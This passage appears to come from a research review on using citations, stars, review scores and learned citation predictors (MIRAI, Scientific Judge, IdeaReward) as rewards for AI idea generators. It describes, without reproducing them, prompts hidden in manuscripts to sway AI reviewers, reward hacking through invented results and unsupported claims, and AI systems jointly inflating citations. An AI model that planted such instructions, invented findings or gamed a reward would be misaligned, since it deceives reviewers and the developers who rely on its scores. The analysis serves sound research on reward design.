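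This proves that citations can be bought but doesn't show how often people buy them. To look for other cases, the researchers gave each scientist a score. They found the largest number n for which n papers each cite the scientist at least n times, then multiplied n by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those papers. In a database of over 200 million papers, 485 scientists scored 5 or more. Four scientists involved in public scandals all scored above 5, while no Nobel laureate scored above 2. A pioneer whose papers people cite together could score high without manipulating citations, and someone who bought one citation in each of a hundred papers would go undetected.

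### Journals that boost other journals

Clarivate, which calculates journals' impact factors, withholds them when a journal gets too many citations from itself or from one other journal. It calls the second pattern citation stacking. In a 2023 case, the journal *Optik* supplied many citations to the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics*. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, found that 99.5% of them went to papers from the two years that count towards the impact factor. Citations beyond what the journals' fields and sizes would predict made up 83% of those the Ukrainian journal received but under 6% of those *Optik* gave.

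CIDRE, the best-known open detection method, misses groups with that imbalance. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2020) introduced the method, which keeps a journal in a suspicious group only if excess citations within the group make up at least 15% of those it gives or receives. In its first test, CIDRE found 12 of 22 groups that Clarivate had suspended. Mohasel Arjomandi later ran it on open data for 15 more recent pairs, and it found none of them. A large journal like *Optik* falls below the 15% threshold, so CIDRE discards it and no longer detects the group. CIDRE could not detect some other pairs because publishers had not shared their reference lists.

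Unusual citation patterns can also have innocent causes. In one of the groups that CIDRE flagged, most of the citations were to a single paper about standard crystallography software. Two journals had told authors who used the software to cite that paper. Retraction Watch (2024) reported Clarivate as saying that it does not "presume a motive" when it withholds an impact factor.

Citation counts are easier to distort in small fields. In 2023, Clarivate dropped mathematics from its list of highly cited researchers because the field was more vulnerable to manipulation, according to *Screening articles by citation reputation* (2025). *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics* (2025) explains that mathematics has fewer papers and citations, so a few practices, such as excessive self-citation and citing each other within a group, can strongly skew the numbers. The same could happen in alignment, where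 a few dozen extra citations can make a paper look important. Clarivate has since restored mathematics and now applies filters for self-citation, retractions and very high output more widely, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*.

### Collusion and hidden instructions in peer review

At many computer science conferences, reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. Members of a collusion ring bid for each other's papers and then review them favourably regardless of quality. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) cites reports by Vijaykumar (2020) and Littman (2021) that such rings have become more common at major conferences.

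Nobody has reliable data on how real colluders behave, so researchers add invented rings to realistic bidding data and test whether algorithms can find them. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) found that every algorithm tested missed some rings larger than any honest group with similar bidding. Detection is difficult because honest specialists also bid for each other's papers, so in a field as small as alignment, an ordinary group of colleagues could easily look like a ring.

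Authors can also target AI reviewers by hiding instructions in their manuscripts. After *Nikkei Asia* reported the practice in July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such manuscripts on arXiv, most of which simply asked for a positive review. The paper rejects the defence that these were traps for reviewers who used AI improperly, because the instructions consistently favoured the authors, whereas a trap could have asked for any unusual phrase.

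Eighteen is a minimum, because a keyword search finds only the expected wording and authors can remove hidden instructions after review. The search also can't show whether any of the 18 papers got a better review. But if about a fifth of ICLR 2026 reviews were entirely AI-written, as Pangram Labs estimated, such instructions had many opportunities to influence reviews.

### Purchased GitHub stars

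*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched all public GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024. It looked for accounts that starred one project and then became inactive, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same projects within 30 days of each other. It found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, about 2% of the total.

Popular projects can receive fake stars they didn't buy, because sellers' accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only projects with a sudden burst of fake stars that made up a substantial share of their total, which left 18,617. At the peak in July 2024, these projects made up 17% of all projects that gained at least 50 stars that month.

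By January 2025, 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. Most had probably spread malware. Of the surviving projects the researchers examined, 17% involved AI, and many of these accompanied academic papers.

Fake stars attracted little real interest. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with only 0.07% more real stars the next month, and after two months the association became negative. That might discourage a startup from using fake stars, but they would still increase a reward based on the star count.

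### What cheap text changes

Buying citations used to require a person to write the papers that contained them. Language models can now write such papers with almost no human effort, and preprint sites are struggling with the volume. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that moderators used to rely on a limit to how fast people could write, which AI has removed. Monthly submissions nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the two-paper limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

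The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), a science blogger, expects large collaborations to divide submissions among their members. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to volunteer moderators' time.

The rise in submissions does not by itself show that citation fraud has increased, but smaller investigations have found evidence that AI-written papers distort citation counts. For *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026), Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues collected 2,988 papers from five suspicious accounts on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share their work. Many of the papers seemed to be AI-written, and about a thousand seemed to exist only to boost citations. They found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists, and 224 of one author's 436 citations came from such groups.

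The researchers could collect only about a quarter of the references, so some lists that looked identical may have differed. But groups with matching lists were about nine times as common per paper as in a collection of physics papers, where missing references also created false matches.

A researcher who gains fake citations may not have arranged them. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes 15 fake papers on the preprint site SSRN that cited the same conference paper. The fake papers were reworded copies of real articles, posted under invented names. The researcher whose work they cited denied any involvement and said he had asked for their removal. SSRN removed all 15. Two of the people who uncovered the network pointed out that someone could plant fake citations to discredit a colleague. A developer who penalized every paper that received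 suspicious citations would make such attacks more useful.

### Why a reward is more exposed than a ranking

A ranking can remain useful despite some cheating. If 1% of authors buy citations, the counts of the other 99% are still about as informative as before, and fear of exposure deters many people from cheating.

Training is different because it keeps strengthening whatever raises the reward. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's papers contains a trick that raises the reward, and each round of training doubles the odds that a paper contains it. After ten rounds, about half of the papers contain the trick.

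The risk of manipulation depends on where the reward comes from. If a developer uses actual citations or stars as the reward, any of the methods above could raise it. If a reward model instead predicts citations from a paper's text, bought citations can mislead it only through its training data. But if the reward model is a language model, the model being trained could manipulate the score directly by hiding instructions in the text it writes.

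AI systems that write papers also choose what to cite. If people write 1,000 papers a year in a field and AI systems write 3,000 with equally long reference lists, three quarters of the citations come from AI systems. If many of these systems are copies of one model, they may favour the same papers without any agreement, so an investigator would find no payment or message to prove collusion. They could also review each other's papers and download each other's code as part of their ordinary work.

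### How well defences work

The simplest defence is to ignore suspicious sources. Retraction Watch's *How to juice your Google Scholar h-index, preprint by preprint* (2025) reports a test of this on an engineer who had posted ten short preprints within two days, each filled with references to his own papers. Before filtering, his h-index was 19, meaning 19 of his papers had at least 19 citations each. The table shows how much filtering reduced it, and includes tests of other defences.

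| Defence | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove self-citations | The engineer's profile | h-index falls from 19 to 13 |
| Remove sources with little or no peer review | The same profile | Falls to 12, or to 9 without self-citations |
| Count only citations in Scopus, a selective database | Five suspicious authors and similar ordinary ones (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Removes 96% of suspicious authors' citations in their peak year, and 43% of ordinary authors' |
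| Check authors' identities | An invented author on four preprint sites (same study) | Only arXiv kept the author out |
| Look for coordinated stars | A known malware campaign (He and colleagues) | Finds 81% of projects and 76% of accounts |
| Look for journals that depend on excess citations | 28 journals that Clarivate listed for stacking (Mohasel Arjomandi) | Finds 10 |

Removing self-citations doesn't filter out bought citations, which come from other people's papers. Counting only citations from selective sources works better but discards many legitimate ones. The loss would be especially large in alignment, where much of the work appears as preprints and forum posts.

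The 81% for GitHub projects probably overstates how much manipulation the method catches. It comes from one large malware campaign, and someone who bought stars carefully would be harder to detect. The method also ignores projects with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, although 40 fake stars could make the code for an academic paper look popular. Nobody can calculate how much manipulation goes undetected without knowing how much there is in total. False accusations are hard to count too. The researchers note that even if 99% of the flagged projects had bought stars, about 180 would be innocent.

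Conferences can make collusion harder without identifying the colluders. One proposal would require every reviewer to bid on at least 20 papers, so that members of a ring can't bid only on each other's papers. *CABAL* (2026), a simulation of collusive bidding, suggests adding some randomness to paper assignments. Both measures could also assign papers to less suitable reviewers, and tests on simulated rings can't show how real colluders would adapt.

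If a developer lowers the reward whenever a detector flags a paper, training favours manipulation that the detector misses. It is safer to keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the results.

A developer could also count only citations, votes and reviews from verified people. Identity checks can stop invented authors but can't show whether a verified person made the judgement themselves. At ICML 2026, for example, more than a fifth of surveyed reviewers admitted using a language model despite a ban.

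Developers have one advantage over GitHub and Google Scholar because they can record everything their own AI systems do. They can exclude every citation, review, star and download those systems produce, whether or not it was meant to raise a score. They can't do the same for other companies' systems, so this defence will weaken as those systems produce more of a field's papers.

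## Models that predict citations: how accurate they are and what they learn

Tong et al. and Kale et al. have both used citation predictors to train systems that write research ideas. Whether this is wise depends on what the predictors have learned. A model could predict citations by recognising good research, or by recognising busy topics, impressive results or the names of well-known products.

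### How to test a predictor fairly

A predictor uses information available when a paper appeared to forecast its citations or pick which of two papers will get more. Researchers usually train it on older papers and test it on newer ones, so that it can't learn from the future. Many also compare papers only within the same field and period, and some hide the authors' names.

Tests of language models need a further check, because the models' training text may include discussion of the test papers. *LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) gave 17 models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers. The models' scores for a paper correlated with its citations at only 0.15, and questions about authors were the most informative. The correlation was a little higher for papers from 2024, which had almost no citations when the models' training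 data ended. Memorised citation counts therefore can't explain the correlation, but early publicity might. The safest test uses papers that appeared after the training data ended.

*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of information for predicting citations. The team trained predictors on AI papers posted to arXiv from October 2023 to September 2024, then forecast first-year citations for papers from the following twelve months. They recorded authors' publications and citations as of the date each paper appeared. The last column uses the earlier conversion.

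| Information the predictor used | Rank correlation | Pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' records and citations to the paper's references | 0.37 | 62% |
| Title and abstract | 0.46 | 65% |
| Title and abstract, plus text from references and the authors' earlier papers | 0.50 | 67% |
| All of these | 0.51 | 67% |
| Best method that an AI agent designed | 0.53 | 68% |

A paper's text predicted its citations better than its authors' records did, and adding the records to the text improved the predictions only a little. Reputation may still have a large effect on citations, because text from the authors' earlier papers can reveal who they are. Even the best method was off by an average of 4.3 citations, for papers that received an average of 5.8.

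### MIRAI

In June 2026, Li and Jacobson released MIRAI, which predicts a paper's citations from its title, abstract and publication date. An existing language model turns the title and abstract into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. A small neural network then uses this list and the date to predict the logarithm of the paper's citations after one, two, three, four and five years.

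Recent papers contribute only citation counts over shorter periods. For a test on papers from early 2021, papers from 2013 to 2015 supplied all five counts, but those from the year before April 2020 supplied only a one-year count.

MIRAI's predictions for the 2021 papers had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the papers' citation counts after five years, which means they ordered about 71% of pairs of papers correctly. The correlation was 0.47 for PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from papers that are themselves central to the literature. Li and Jacobson think PageRank is harder to predict because it depends on the later success of the citing papers.

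The date split is imperfect because the language model that encoded the text dates from 2025 and may have learned which 2021 papers became famous, even though the network itself was trained only on data available by 2021. This leak is probably not the main reason for MIRAI's accuracy, because its predictions for papers from early 2024 had a rank correlation of 0.58 with two-year citations. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with no special training for the task, reached 0.34 on the same papers.

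Li and Jacobson did not normalize citations by field, which is a more serious problem for a reward. They considered the available field labels too coarse and relied on the network to infer a paper's field from its text. The network can therefore score well partly by learning which fields collect many citations. Suppose two fields are equally large, a typical paper in one gets four times as many citations as a typical paper in the other, and the natural logarithms of citation counts have a standard deviation of 1.2 within each field. A predictor that used only a paper's field would have a correlation of 0.5 with log citations, but it would be useless for choosing between two ideas for the same research goal.

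MIRAI's top predictions also show that hiding authors' names doesn't hide who wrote a paper. Of the 20 papers from April 2025 to April 2026 with the highest predicted citations, almost all introduce new AI models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Eight of them have "Technical Report" in their titles. The predictions may well be right, because people who use a model often cite its report. But a reward based on them would favour announcing another large model over studying how existing models fail.

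Li and Jacobson also used MIRAI to help choose among AI-written research ideas. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.4 rated the chosen ideas 0.8 points higher for significance and 0.2 points higher for clarity than ideas produced without selection. Its ratings for novelty and technical soundness did not differ reliably between the two groups. A language model's ratings are weak evidence of quality, but this pattern would be expected if citations reflect importance better than correctness.

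### Scientific Judge

Tong and colleagues' predictor, Scientific Judge, compares two papers instead of scoring them separately. In the August 2026 version of their study, they made 720,341 training pairs from arXiv papers published through 2024. The two papers in a pair came from the same narrow category, such as computer vision, and appeared at about the same time. One had at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the larger count. A pair with 100 and 80 citations would not qualify, because the gap is only 20% of the larger count.

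The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of a pair of papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which will have more citations. In training, it received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. About 83% of the pairs came from physics and 10% from computer science.

The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers held out from training. The best version of the judge got 82.7% right, compared with 69.7% for the same model before training and 81.6% for GPT-5.4. Its 11-pair lead over GPT-5.4 could easily be chance. In computer science, GPT-5.4 led by 87.5% to 83.5%, although it may have had an advantage because its training data included material about these papers.

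Tong and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the judge chose the right paper both times. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the paper listed first would score 0%. If they had scored the two answers separately, the judge's accuracy would have been between 82.7% and 91.4%.

But Scientific Judge's test pairs were easier than random pairs, because one paper in each pair had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. Suppose the natural logarithms of citations have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a predictor has a correlation of 0.6 with them. The predictor would order 70% of random pairs correctly, and 85% of pairs in which one paper has ten times as many citations as the other. Scientific Judge's 82.7% accuracy therefore doesn't show that it predicts citations better than MIRAI.

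The judge also did well on newer papers and on signals it had not trained on:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers published through 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Altmetric scores | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Review scores and citations are only weakly related among accepted papers, so it is surprising that a judge trained on citations predicted ICLR review scores better than it predicted citations. This may be partly because the papers in each pair had very different review scores. Abstracts must also contain a lot of information about review scores, since the model got more than three quarters of these pairs right before any training on citations. For example, an abstract may say that a method beats all earlier ones, or its writing may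 show that the authors are experienced.

Much of what the judge learned seems specific to a field. When Tong and colleagues trained a version only on computer science, its accuracy on physics rose by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 points for the version trained on all fields. Having less training data could explain some of this difference, but the difference would also fit with the judge having partly learned which topics physicists cite.

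To test simpler explanations, the researchers made 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, and 245 pairs of papers on similar topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points on these pairs, so the judge didn't improve only by recognising prominent authors or broad topics. But the pairs still used ordinary abstracts, with the authors' own wording and results.

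### Ideas without results

A developer who trains a model to propose research needs to score ideas before anyone has results. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this purpose, IdeaRewardBench, released in November. A language model turned each paper into an anonymous "idea card" that gives the title, research question, motivation, method and experiment plan but leaves out the findings.

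Each citation pair had two recent AI papers from the same category and three-month period, with very similar content according to an automated measure. The better cited paper had at least 30 citations and at least twice as many per day as the other. Each review pair had one accepted and one rejected paper from the same conference and research area, with average scores at least half a point apart.

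Two experts also judged which idea was better in 100 more pairs. Half of these pairs contained a human's idea and a language model's, and the other half contained two ideas from language models. Random guessing would score 50% on every part of the test.

| Evaluator | Citation pairs | Review pairs | Human idea against model idea | Two model ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Judge | 60.6% | 51.6% | 20% | 52% |
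| GPT-5.5 with a prompt | 58.8% | 58.0% | 79% | 82% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with a prompt | 57.6% | 62.8% | 81% | 91% |
| IdeaReward | 72.4% | 67.8% | 98% | 94% |
| Number of pairs | 827 | 1,580 | 50 | 50 |

Scientific Judge scored highest on citation pairs among the 23 existing evaluators in the test, although its lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. On review pairs, it did little better than guessing. When a pair had one human idea and one model idea, it agreed with the experts only 20% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so it must have systematically favoured something the experts didn't. Xin and colleagues found similarly low scores for reward models built for general chatbot answers, and attribute those scores to a bias towards text from language models.

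The result for pairs of model-generated ideas matters most for training, because a training run compares one model's ideas with each other. With only 50 pairs, 52% is a rough estimate, but ordinary language models did far better on the same pairs. These pairs may have been fairly easy to judge, since some probably compared a strong model's idea with a much weaker model's.

### Why the judge's score fell

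Scientific Judge's accuracy on citation pairs fell from 82.7% to 60.6% on a new test, even though guessing scores higher on that test than on the old one. The age of the papers can't explain much of the drop, because the judge scored 83.1% on abstracts from 2025. The size of the citation gaps can't explain much of it either, because both tests required at least a twofold difference and a similar minimum number of citations.

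Missing results probably explain part of the drop. A proposal to detect lies by reading a model's internal activity may get hundreds of citations if it works and few if it doesn't. The abstract usually reveals whether it worked, but the card shouldn't. The cards also follow one template, which removes many differences in writing, and the topics are closely matched, so the judge can't simply choose the busier one.

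The unfamiliar format is another likely cause. The judge was trained on abstracts, while the cards are longer and include detailed plans for experiments. It might have done better with some training on cards. Tong and colleagues also trained judges of several sizes, and one with 4 billion parameters scored 77.3% on the main test, so other researchers' results depend on which version they use.

People could apparently still predict citation order from the cards. In a check on 50 citation pairs, two annotators' final choices agreed with the citations 84% of the time, though with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The 84% is surprisingly high, given how weakly expert ratings usually correlate with citations in computer science. The annotators may have recognised some of the papers, and well-cited papers are easiest to recognise.

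The card format can't explain everything, because the judge saw the same kind of card for citation pairs and review pairs but did clearly better than guessing only on citation pairs. Its high accuracy on ICLR abstracts may therefore have come mostly from reported results and presentation. A cleaner comparison would give the judge the original abstracts of the IdeaRewardBench papers, then remove the results, the original wording and the topic differences one at a time.

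### Training on several signals

Xin and colleagues also trained their own reward model, IdeaReward, on 19,670 pairs of idea cards. Some pairs came from review scores and some from citations. For others, they used language models to create a better and a worse idea, for example by weakening one aspect of a proposal, such as its feasibility.

IdeaReward scores each idea separately. If two ideas score r₁ and r₂, the model's estimated probability that the first is better is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). A lead of one point gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the preferred idea in each pair gets a high probability.

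The better of IdeaReward's two versions, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 72.4% on citation pairs and 67.8% on review pairs. Xin and colleagues see this as evidence for combining several signals, and it may be, but IdeaReward also had the advantage of training on idea cards. They could separate the two explanations by training one model on cards with citation labels alone and another on cards with all the signals.

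IdeaReward's 98% score on pairs with a human idea is limited evidence that it can judge quality. Its training data included pairs of human and model ideas, so it may have learned to recognise whether a person or a model wrote an idea. That would raise its benchmark score without helping it compare ideas from the same model.

Xin and colleagues also tested IdeaReward on the more practical task of choosing among ideas written by a language model. The model wrote seven ideas for each of 60 topics, and IdeaReward and three other evaluators each picked one. Two experts then compared the picks, though nobody carried out the research. Excluding ties, the experts preferred IdeaReward's pick to a general reward model's 82% of the time, to GLM-5.2's 69% and to GPT-5.5's 63%. The result against GPT-5.5 was not statistically significant, and the one against GLM-5.2 was borderline.

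This is modest but useful evidence that IdeaReward can help choose among ideas. It is weaker evidence that the model would be a safe reward for training, because a training run gives much more opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes than picking the best of seven ideas does.

### Changing one part of a paper

Changing one part of a paper at a time can also show what a predictor relies on. In *LLM4Impact*, Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026) did this with a predictor that combines a paper's text with its authors, venue, date and references. They varied these details for 20 computer science papers and recorded how the predicted citations changed.

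Changing the venue had the largest effect in every predictor compared, while changing the authors had a much smaller one. A famous venue can be evidence of quality because reviewers selected the paper, but it also brings readers. If a reward model's input included the venue, a system that writes papers could raise its score by falsely claiming acceptance at a leading conference. The authors' fame may still matter despite the small effect of changing them, because the venue and references may already contain much of the same information.

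The researchers then changed the abstracts. In the larger version of their model, keeping only the first sentence lowered the predicted five-year total by 48 citations on average. Substituting another paper's abstract lowered it by 35, but shuffling the sentences lowered it by only 1. A smaller version's predictions changed more in every case, and shuffling still had the least effect.

The predictor therefore uses the content of an abstract, but the order of its sentences hardly affects the prediction. This is a reason to doubt that the prediction depends on whether a paper's conclusions follow from its evidence. The test is not conclusive, because each sentence stayed intact and a good reader can often work out the original order. Twenty papers are also too few to show how the predictor performs on computer science papers in general.

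Predictors also go out of date. Cao and colleagues trained theirs on papers from 2005 to 2017, and its average error was about 11% larger on papers from 2018 to 2020 than on held-out papers from the training years. Computer science had the largest errors and the largest increase of any field. A developer would have to keep retraining such a model.

### What remains after topic and presentation

Predictors seem to learn something beyond broad topic and writing style. Scientific Judge and IdeaReward both do better than guessing on citation pairs that cover similar topics, follow a common template and report no results.

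The size of this remaining signal depends on how much the papers' citation counts differed. Suppose the better cited paper typically had ten times as many citations as the other, and the logarithms of citations again have a standard deviation of 1.2. IdeaReward's 72.4% would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.4 with log citations, and Scientific Judge's 60.6% to about 0.2. If citations correlate with quality at 0.5 and the predictions are related to quality only through citations, the predictions' correlations with quality would be about 0.2 and 0.1, and the predictors would put 56% and 53% of random pairs in the right order of quality.

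These models may partly learn to judge whether a study can succeed. Xin and colleagues tested IdeaReward on pairs of papers in which reviewers had rated one higher on a particular quality, such as feasibility or significance. IdeaReward did well at identifying the more feasible idea. Most other evaluators did badly on feasibility and best on significance, possibly because researchers make the importance of important work obvious when they describe it.

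The cards could also still contain less useful cues. One of two papers on the same topic may use a more fashionable method, and an experiment plan that needs hundreds of chips suggests a large company. The cards may also contain hindsight, because they come from finished papers. One example card states that a mathematical result "can be proven", which the authors presumably learned by proving it. A new proposal would lack that information, so predictors may do worse on real proposals than on these cards.

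To judge novelty, an evaluator has to know about earlier work that the proposal may not mention, and use that knowledge. Xin and colleagues gave four other evaluators 50 ideas from published papers, and even the best one rated 42% of them as novel. Another used its search tool to find the original paper for 80% of the ideas but still rated all 50 as novel.

None of these studies shows that a citation predictor can recognise correct research. A developer could test this by writing two versions of a proposal for an honesty test, one sound and one flawed because a model could pass the test by refusing to answer difficult questions. A predictor that gives both versions the same score would be unsafe as the only reward for alignment research, however well it predicts citations.

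## Idea generators trained or scored on predicted impact

A citation predictor that is only slightly better than guessing can still change an idea generator a lot, because training applies the predictor to thousands of ideas. Language models rate the resulting ideas as more impactful, but whether the ideas lead to better research is much less clear.

### Scientific Thinker

Tong and colleagues used Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up study. The training set contained 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025. For each paper, Scientific Thinker wrote eight ideas, and a 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge compared all 28 pairs. An idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won.

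Suppose the model reads a paper on lie detection and writes only four ideas, which form six pairs. The last column shows each reward after the normalization described earlier.

| Idea | Wins against | Reward | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a detector for longer conversations | B, C, D | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B: a new benchmark for detectors | C, D | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C: a test of whether models can evade the detector | D | 0.33 | −0.45 |
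| D: a replication of the original paper | none | 0.00 | −1.34 |

Win rates compare ideas only with others in the same group, so four poor ideas would get the same rewards as four excellent ones. A tiny advantage that the judge always notices counts as much as a large one. The average reward is always one half, so a developer can't use it to see whether the ideas are improving.

Tong and colleagues therefore compared the trained model's ideas with those it wrote before training. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on each pair. The larger version of Scientific Thinker, with 30 billion parameters, won 81.5% of 200 comparisons and 83.0% of another 200 based on papers published after the training period. Its average win rate against ideas from the three judging models rose from 30% before training to 54% afterwards.

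Most of the improvement did not depend on citation data. Tong and colleagues repeated the training using the judge's original language model, which had not been trained to predict citations, and the resulting model still won 73.0% of the first set of comparisons and 70.5% of the second. If win rates follow the formula that turns IdeaReward's scores into probabilities, the model trained with Scientific Judge would beat the one trained with the original language model about 62% of the time on the first set and 67% on the second. Citation data seems to have helped, but other language models already largely agreed with the reward from an ordinary language model.

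The evaluation can't distinguish better ideas from ideas that language models predict will be cited. The three evaluators and the reward model received the same prompt, to judge which paper has the higher citation count. Tong and colleagues defend this choice by showing that the evaluators' majority vote picks the more cited paper in 84.4% of Scientific Judge's main test pairs. But language models did much worse when Xin and colleagues tested them on ideas without results.

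Some of the evaluators' reasons have little to do with research quality. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro favoured the trained model's idea partly because it was "better-branded", and in another it mentioned "trending" methods. GLM-5 gave a better reason in the first case, that other researchers could adopt the idea without changing a model's earlier training. Being easy to adopt is part of being useful to later work, but it doesn't show that the idea would succeed.

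### Predicted citation bands as a reward

Kale and colleagues scored each idea separately instead of comparing pairs. Their five bands ran from under about 0.3 citations a year to 40 or more, with the other boundaries at 5 and 15. They sampled 100,000 papers so that the bands were nearly equal in size. They used half the papers for the reward model and half for the idea generator, which reduced the risk that the generator would exploit the reward model's memorization of particular papers.

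The reward model chose the right band for 48.0% of test papers, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for random guessing. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true bands. MIRAI's correlation was 0.62, but the reward model isn't necessarily more accurate, because its balanced test sample contains many more extremely well cited papers than a random sample would, which raises the correlation.

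Much of this accuracy probably comes from recognising popular research goals. A simple model based on word frequencies reached a correlation of 0.51 from the goal alone, and adding the idea raised it to only 0.55. In training, all the ideas in a group share one goal, so knowing which goals attract citations doesn't help rank them. Each paper supplied just one goal and one idea, so the reward model had little chance to learn which of two ideas for the same goal would do better, and its accuracy on that comparison is unknown.

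The generator first learned to imitate ideas from papers in all five bands, then went through reinforcement learning, writing four ideas for each goal. Kale and colleagues tested it on 7,472 goals from other papers. Three OpenAI models judged whether each new idea would have at least as much scientific impact as the original paper's idea. Their prompt included an instruction to answer no if unsure.

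| Evaluator | Impactful before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority of the three | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three evaluators rated the final generator highest, so the training clearly changed something that affects their ratings. But they disagreed widely about how many ideas were impactful. GPT-5.1, the newest, rejected four fifths of the final generator's ideas. The majority figure closely follows GPT-4o's because GPT-4.1 accepted most ideas and GPT-5.1 accepted few, which often left GPT-4o with the deciding vote.

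Most of the generator's successes came against papers with few citations. Kale and colleagues also weighted each success by the original paper's citation band, from 1 for the least cited to 5 for the most cited. Based on their totals, the final generator's successes had an average weight of about 1.5, compared with 2.9 for all the test papers. An average that low is possible only if at least three quarters of the successes came against papers with under 5 citations a year. The prompt may explain part of this pattern, because it revealed each original paper's band and asked for a higher standard when the band was high. Either way, the 51.7% doesn't show that the generator's ideas can compete with highly cited research.

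Kale and colleagues did not run a control in which the reward came from an ordinary language model. Such a control reproduced most of Scientific Thinker's improvement, so it could plausibly reproduce much of theirs too.

### Claims about experiments that nobody ran

Kale and colleagues print five sample ideas from the final generator. One describes a fake-face detector that achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets with significantly fewer labelled examples than traditional methods need, although nobody had built the system or run the experiment. The prompt had banned the phrase "state-of-the-art" and any discussion of expected outcomes.

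This looks like reward exploitation, because impressive results attract citations and a text generator can easily invent them. But the sample doesn't establish that the reward caused the claim. The imitation stage had already produced similar language, including a promise of "better performance" in another sample. The reward model's training data was also supposed to exclude results, which would have made the model less likely to score such claims highly, although the automatic extraction may have let some through. Kale and colleagues don't report how often false claims appeared at each stage. A developer could count them, then delete them from the ideas and check whether the predicted citation band falls.

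Scientific Thinker has a similar problem, which began before training. Its prompt asks for an abstract like a typical academic paper's, and in all three published cases the model's abstracts included invented experimental results both before and after training. Scientific Judge learned from real abstracts, where strong results are usually evidence of successful work, so it may reward invented ones. Tong and colleagues did not test whether training made these claims bolder or more frequent.

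The samples from Kale and colleagues also suggest that a generator may be rewarded for adding technical detail that doesn't make its proposals sound. The final generator's ideas contain more named components, and the face-detection idea introduces six abbreviations in one paragraph. Kale and colleagues see this as useful technical detail, which their evaluators' prompt also rewards. But another idea describes self-supervised training, which is meant to work without labels, as learning from "labeled positives and negatives".

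In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that a generator can earn undeserved rewards by, for example, claiming without support that experiments have been completed. They trained reward models on individual researchers' ratings of ideas rather than on citations, and added two safeguards. One language model rewrites every idea in neutral wording before the reward model scores it, and another subtracts points for faults such as presenting expected outcomes as established results. These safeguards address the right problem, but a generator could still learn to make false claims that the second language model misses.

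Two PhD researchers each compared ideas from a generator trained on their own ratings with ideas from GPT-4.1. Together they preferred the trained generators' ideas in 36 of 60 pairs, a result that could easily be due to chance.

The reward models provide stronger evidence about using language models as evaluators. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores for 2,000 ideas, then tested how well it predicted the other raters' preferences. Reward models trained on one researcher's ratings ordered about 75% of pairs the way the other researcher did. Those trained on three language models' ratings agreed with the researchers on only 46% to 67% of pairs. Two researchers are a very small sample, and they gave overall ratings while the language models scored separate qualities. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that human experts would share language models' approval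 of ideas from Scientific Thinker or from Kale and colleagues' generator.

### Training on review scores

Review scores have produced a clearer sign of exploitation. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model, CycleReviewer, on the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. The model predicted conference decisions with 74% accuracy, about the same as an individual human reviewer.

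A second model, CycleResearcher, learned to write complete papers from lists of references. It wrote three papers for each list, CycleReviewer scored them, and training moved CycleResearcher toward papers like the highest-scoring one and away from papers like the lowest-scoring one. The researchers prominently disclose that, to save time, they had CycleResearcher invent its experimental results. The reward could therefore depend only on whether a paper looked like one that reviewers would accept, not on whether its method worked.

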